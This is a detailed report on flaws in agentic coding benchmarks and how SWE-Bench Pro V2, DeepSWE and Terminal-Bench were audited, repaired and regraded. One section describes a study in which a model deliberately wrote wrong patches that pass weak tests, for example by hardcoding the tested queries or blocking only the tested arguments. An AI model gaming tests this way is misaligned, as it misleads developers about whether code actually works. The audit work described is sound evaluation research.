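Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes what happened when the company varied only the computing resources. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same Claude model with the same agent program scored 6 points higher without resource limits than with the recommended amounts strictly enforced. There were two separate effects:

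- Up to three times the recommended resources, fewer containers crashed. The share of tasks lost to such errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores did not change measurably, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway.
- Beyond that, scores rose by almost 4 points, while crashes fell by only another 1.6. Agents could now install large libraries or run memory-hungry tests that had been out of reach.

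In one task, some models first installed a full set of data-analysis packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others did the mathematics with Python's standard library and needed far less of it. A tight memory limit favours the second approach, so evaluators with different machines may rank the same models differently.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but it did not measure this. It advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. For a mined benchmark, a 3-point threshold may be too strict if only memory differs, but it is hardly too strict once differences between runs and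 agent programs are included.

Anthropic recommends that each task specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten credits Gian Segato, who wrote the Anthropic study, with devising the method that the newer benchmark used to set its resources.

### Would the maintainers accept the change?

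Even a perfectly measured resolved rate of 60% would not mean that a project could merge 60% of a model's patches. METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They worked on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing who had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had once merged them all. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

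Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem. Fussiness about details probably explains little of the gap between the test scores and the maintainers' decisions. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if it was more than 80% of the way to an acceptable change. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

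METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. METR checked this by reviewing failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for one of them. With so few tasks, the true share of tasks with valid failed patches could be as high as about 19%, so the result is consistent with the evidence that many of Verified's tests are overspecified.

The reviews were also not fully realistic. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the issues were old, and the maintainers may have recognised some human patches. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

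### What to publish with a score

To address these problems, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the evaluators did about leakage and how much uncertainty remains. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise scores on internal benchmarks. For instance, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE" benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not say what the benchmark contains.

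This is a reasonable demand, and researchers have already produced most of the information it requires for public benchmarks. OpenAI published the results of its audit of Pro but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can calculate a score on the tasks it considered sound. For held-back tasks, a builder might have to publish only totals, because a list of unstated requirements would give away part of the answers.

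For each individual score, evaluators should publish the following:

| Information | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| Version of the tasks and the grader | Tell a better model from a repaired test |
| Image digests | Run the same software |
| Model version, reasoning effort, agent program and its settings | Compare like with like |
| Network policy and treatment of the repository's history | Judge whether the model could have looked up the fix |
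| Processors, memory and time limits | Repeat the conditions |
| Number of runs, and the rule for repeating failed attempts | Judge the role of luck |
| Excluded tasks, with reasons | Calculate the score's possible range |
| Result of every task in every run | Make paired comparisons and correct for faults found later |

Excluding tasks can change a score as much as a new model release does. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of Verified's 500 tasks because of technical problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would have solved.

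Some evaluators already meet much of this standard. Epoch AI reports pass@1 over four complete runs of the DeepSWE benchmark, and its data include pass@4 and the variation between runs. Dan and colleagues list their software versions and release every task's grades from both the agent's own container and the clean one.

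## Repairing, renewing or replacing a benchmark

The owners of a flawed benchmark can repair its tasks, keep replacing them with tasks from newer commits, or stop mining commits and have people write tasks from scratch. Scale AI worked with Reflection AI to repair SWE-Bench Pro and released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026.

### How SWE-Bench Pro V2 came about

Dan and colleagues started with the 731 public tasks. A first automated audit flagged 387 of them, and engineers revised these in batches until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. Two further audits then flagged 200 tasks:

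- An AI agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch, without running anything, and a person reviewed its findings. This flagged 161 tasks.
- Four combinations of model and agent program attempted every task, and another model judged whether each failure was the agent's fault or the task's. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new.

The second audit found faults that are hard to see until a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. One task is to make the security scanner vuls list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name is unreadable, vuls should use the name of the application's folder instead. Two of the four combinations did this and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test requires `Sample`. The reference patch removes the `.app` ending, a step that isn't in the instruction.

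Twenty-three contracted engineers checked every flag, each reviewing tasks in a programming language they use at work. They spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task, and rejected the flags on 45 tasks. In 26 of those, the audit had wrongly flagged the instruction for giving away the solution.

The engineers required each instruction to state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it. For example, the vuls instruction now says that the program drops the `.app` ending. The engineers didn't alter tests to fit an instruction or rewrite an instruction to fit a wrong test, so when the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task.

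A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The edit stayed only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a good check that the edited instruction contains enough information, although one passing solution doesn't prove that every correct solution would pass.

A final review of the whole set changed another 340 tasks, 223 of them only in their grading files. These are the totals, with each task counted under its main defect:

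| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grader or the image is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

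That left 642 tasks, including 251 that changed only through improvements to the shared grader.

The repairs and discards together cover 66% of the original tasks, but not all of these tasks were unfair. Many of the grader repairs only made the tests run more reliably, and the 15 "other" repairs reworded instructions without fixing a defect. The first four rows, which correspond roughly to the faults OpenAI looked for, total 212 tasks, or 29%. This is close to OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, although the two groups may not have picked the same tasks.

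SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another group's repair of the same benchmark, was less extensive. According to Dan and colleagues, its builders revised 102 tasks that public reports and outside audits had identified, then had models attempt the revised tasks as a check. This approach takes much less expert time, but it misses faults that nobody has reported. A model may also pass a revised task because it remembers a detail that the instruction still lacks.

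V2's ban on loosening tests also has a drawback. Dan and colleagues argue that a weaker test changes what the benchmark measures. But when a test requires an arbitrary detail, their rule means either lengthening the instruction or losing the task.

### Weak tests that survived the repair

When V2's engineers found that a task's existing tests checked too little, they discarded the task rather than write new tests, except in one case where they added a single check. In one discarded Flipt task, a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed the tests. Weak tests that the audits missed stayed in the benchmark.

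To find tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write such patches for 100 sampled tasks. The model attempted each task twice, once with only the information an agent normally gets and once with the tests visible. A patch counted as wrong only if it failed an additional test that the reference patch passed.

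On 23 of the 100 tasks, the model wrote a wrong patch that passed the tests. One such patch replaced a query-rewriting program with a table of the 16 search queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests. In 35 more tasks, a patch passed but Rajan's checks did not establish whether it was wrong. Given the sample of 100, the share of V2 tasks with tests that accept such a wrong patch could plausibly be from 16% to 32%.

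The 23% are tasks on which a deliberate attempt to cheat succeeds, often when the cheater can see the tests. The share of ordinary passes that are wrong is probably much lower. The flaws are more dangerous if developers use the tasks for training, because rewarding a model for passing the tests also rewards it for exploiting the flaws.

For each of the 23 tasks, Rajan wrote a test that rejects the wrong patch, and a later version of V2 could add these tests. But generated tests need checking first. In one of Rajan's experiments on SWE-bench Verified, 65 of 105 model-written tests failed on the reference patch.

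### What a benchmark can measure near 100%

Every V2 task has been solved by at least one leading system, which is good evidence that none of them is impossible. It also leaves little room at the top:

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
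| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Dan and colleagues accept that small differences between the best systems mean nothing, but argue that V2 is still useful for comparing cheaper models and the costs of systems that solve the same tasks. Kimi K3, for instance, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the agent program Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent. A company that sells a coding agent can also run V2 after each update, since a failure on a task that every recent system solves suggests that the update broke something.

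The Hard part consists of tasks that at least two of five model families failed. It clearly separates some systems, but not the top four from each other. GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the other 591 tasks, but GPT-6-Astra solved 46 of the Hard tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30.

When tasks are chosen because models failed them, some of those failures come from bad luck or from the task itself. In the final review, 39 of the 51 Hard instructions were edited after their selection, so some of these tasks may have qualified because their instructions were poor. Models whose failures helped to choose the tasks will also tend to look worse on them than models that weren't used in the selection.

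Repairing a benchmark cannot remove fixes that a model has already memorised. The original fixes are older than all the models in the table, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their network restrictions do not address memorisation. Some of the 99.4% may therefore come from recalling those fixes.

### Replacing tasks with newer commits

Renewing a benchmark deals with memorisation directly. *Live-SWE-agent* explains that collecting tasks by hand is too slow for this, so agents did much of the work for SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench.

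Renewing a benchmark with recent pull requests does little about unfair tests, because a pull request from last month has the same kind of tests as one from 2019. A builder who skips human checks to keep up with the renewal schedule will probably include more unfair tests.

Human checking looks practical for small sets. The engineers who produced V2 of SWE-bench Pro spent an average of 33 minutes on each of its 731 tasks. At that rate, checking SWE-rebench's 57 tasks from February 2026 would take about 32 hours, and checking the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would take nearly 18,000. Both estimates are probably too low, because people had already worked on SWE-bench Pro's instructions before the repair began.

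Renewing a benchmark also makes scores harder to compare, because one month's tasks may be easier than another's. Running the older models on the new tasks as well solves this, but only as long as companies keep those models available. Dan and colleagues paid $2.30 to $3 per task for leading models, and at that rate running ten systems on 57 tasks would cost at most about $1,700.

### DeepSWE's tasks and tests

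Datacurve, a company that produces training data for coding models, released DeepSWE in May 2026. DeepSWE's 113 tasks are set in 91 active open-source projects, compared with 11 for the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. People wrote the tasks from scratch, and the solutions were never merged into the projects, so a model has no merged pull request to recall or look up.

James Shi of Datacurve described the process in a talk. The task authors are often maintainers or regular contributors to the projects, and they compete for bounties on the company's platform. Because they know a project well, they can judge whether it would plausibly accept such a change. The instructions average 2,158 characters, about half the length of Pro's, and the reference patches average 668 lines, roughly five times as many as Pro's.

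The tests are meant to check only behaviour that a user of the code can observe. For example, a task might be to let a program call a user's function at a certain moment, whether that function finishes at once or takes a while. A behavioural test supplies one function of each kind and checks that both have finished before the program continues. The result does not depend on what the agent named its internal functions or where it put them.

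Datacurve also searched the original projects in June for changes that resembled its tasks, and *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that it found none. That rules out copying from the projects up to that date.

Shi said that a review by experts and a language model had found fewer wrong rejections and fewer wrong acceptances than in Pro, for which Datacurve had estimated rates of 24% and 8.5% respectively. Datacurve's later technical report describes its measurement more cautiously, as the rate at which the tests and a model judge disagreed. This is not a true error rate, because the judge may be wrong when they disagree.

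### Independent audits of DeepSWE

Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, began by running each reference solution through its own tests. All 113 failed at first because the test machine was missing a Docker component. After Kim fixed this, four still failed, even when run alone. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests flaky or the dependencies out of date. Version 1.1, released in June, fixed outdated dependencies and removed some flaky tests. By November Rajan could use 112 of the 113 tasks, so at most one reference solution still failed.

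Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of those 112 tasks (8%), compared with 23% of the V2 sample. Behavioural tests written for the purpose were harder to exploit than inherited ones, at least for this attacker.

Rajan also examined 1,344 patches from five leading models that had passed DeepSWE's tests. Of these, 542 gave a different answer from the reference solution on something the instruction states. Two models screened these differences and both marked 47 of the patches as wrong. A stricter model review confirmed 12 as wrong, classed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. By that count, 0.9% of the passes were wrong, whereas Yao and colleagues had overturned 43.5%.

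The two studies may agree more than these figures suggest. About 40% of the patches in Rajan's study differed from the reference solution on a stated requirement, which is close to the share that Yao and colleagues overturned. Much of the gap probably comes from the studies' different methods for judging whether a difference was a mistake. Rajan's figure is a minimum, partly because it omits tasks that had already been fixed or excluded. No person labelled any of Rajan's cases. Having engineers read a sample of the disputed patches would be the best way to narrow the range.

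In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led DeepSWE 1.1 with 70%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of eight models with 12%. By autumn, the best score listed in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* was 79.0%, which Meta reported for its model Muse Wonder. DeepSWE can therefore still separate leading models, but only when their scores differ by a fairly large amount, because with 113 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a score of 79% a margin of error of about ±7.5 points.

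### Mined or purpose-written tasks

When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, it called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. It pointed out that issues and pull requests come from people working together, often after long discussions, so the description, code and tests do not always form a self-contained task. OpenAI expects the new benchmarks to be just as realistic and easier for people to oversee.

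The case for mining tasks from version histories is that somebody needed each change. People who invent tasks may choose interesting, self-contained ones that are easy to test, and leave out the dull or awkward work that fills much of a programmer's week. Deng and colleagues made "diverse, real-world task selection" one of the three principles behind SWE-Bench Pro.

DeepSWE gives this argument some support. Shi acknowledged that it has too few tasks about locating bugs or reorganising code, although engineers spend a lot of time on both. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark that rearranges existing instructions to resemble ordinary user requests, considered using DeepSWE and found only 19 suitable tasks, all requests for new features.

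But the best-known mined benchmarks aren't very representative either. Epoch AI notes that screening for SWE-bench Verified favoured clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, unlike what most engineers face. Most of the benchmark's tasks are simple bug fixes from a few projects. DeepSWE covers many more projects than Verified or the public part of Pro, so realistic changes are a better argument for mining than variety is.

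Benchmarks with tasks written from scratch also need maintenance. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks for agents that work on a command line, went through human review, automated audits and attempts to cheat before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found faults in 28 of the tasks. In 57% of these, the instruction did not match the tests, and in 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a package or a website.

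Purpose-written tasks seem better for comparing the strongest models, mainly because there is no merged fix for a model to remember or retrieve. Mining remains the practical way to get thousands of tasks or to study the changes projects actually make. An experienced developer can also combine the two methods by taking a task from a real change and writing new behavioural tests for it. This would avoid many of the problems with inherited tests, although the original fix would still be public.

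### When a correction makes scores incomparable

A repaired benchmark needs a new version number, because repairs change scores. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on the repaired version, 2.1. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order stayed much the same. Five tasks, on which the old tests had often rejected correct solutions, accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. The two weakest agents scored lower on the new version, probably because most of the repaired tasks were still too hard for them.

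*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, identifies the exact tasks, code, websites and system images of each release in a list. The builders never edit an old release, and they compare results only within one release.

Whether old answers remain useful depends on what changed:

| Change | What to do with old results |
|---|---|
| Tests, parser or other grading code | Grade the stored patches again |
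| Removal of a task | Recalculate the old score without it |
| Instruction | Run the agent again |
| The agent's image, network access or time limit | Run the agent again |

When V2's grader stopped failing on the edited Flipt configuration file, for example, patches that had failed could pass without changes. The vuls repair is different because it changed the instruction, and an agent that reads the new one will write different code. A stored patch that returns `Sample.app` follows the old instruction, which the benchmark no longer uses.

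V2 changed the instructions of 167 of its 642 tasks, leaving 475 whose stored patches seem suitable for regrading. But it also removed a line from every instruction that told agents not to edit tests, and it blocked access to published fixes. Even one line can change how agents work. According to Shi, Pro's standard instructions told agents that they need not write tests, which discouraged even strong models from checking their own work. Regrading old patches can therefore show the effect of the new grader, but it cannot produce a V2 score.

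Version 1.1 of DeepSWE changed both the agent's environment and the grading, so Datacurve ran the models again and published the new version as a separate dataset. Scores for most of the ten configurations it ran on both versions changed by less than four points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

Regrading is possible only if somebody has kept the patches. SWE-bench keeps all official leaderboard submissions in a public repository, and Rajan was able to use 134 of them. A careful regrading has four steps:

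1. Run the new grader on the reference patch, which must pass, and on an empty patch, which must fail.
2. Run the *old* grader on the stored patches. If it no longer gives the old results, the environment has changed or the tests are flaky.
3. Run the new grader on every stored patch, including those that failed before.
4. Read a sample of the patches whose grades changed.

The third step is easy to cut short by regrading only the patches that passed. Rajan ran new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks on all 437 patches that had passed, and 31 failed. Twelve were the patches already judged wrong, and nobody had reviewed the other 19. This is a sensible way to find wrong passes, but if the new version also loosens an unfair test, the evaluator has to regrade the failures too.

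The regrading script must also stop with an error if a patch does not apply completely. One of Rajan's own scripts applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest without warning, and ran the tests on the result.
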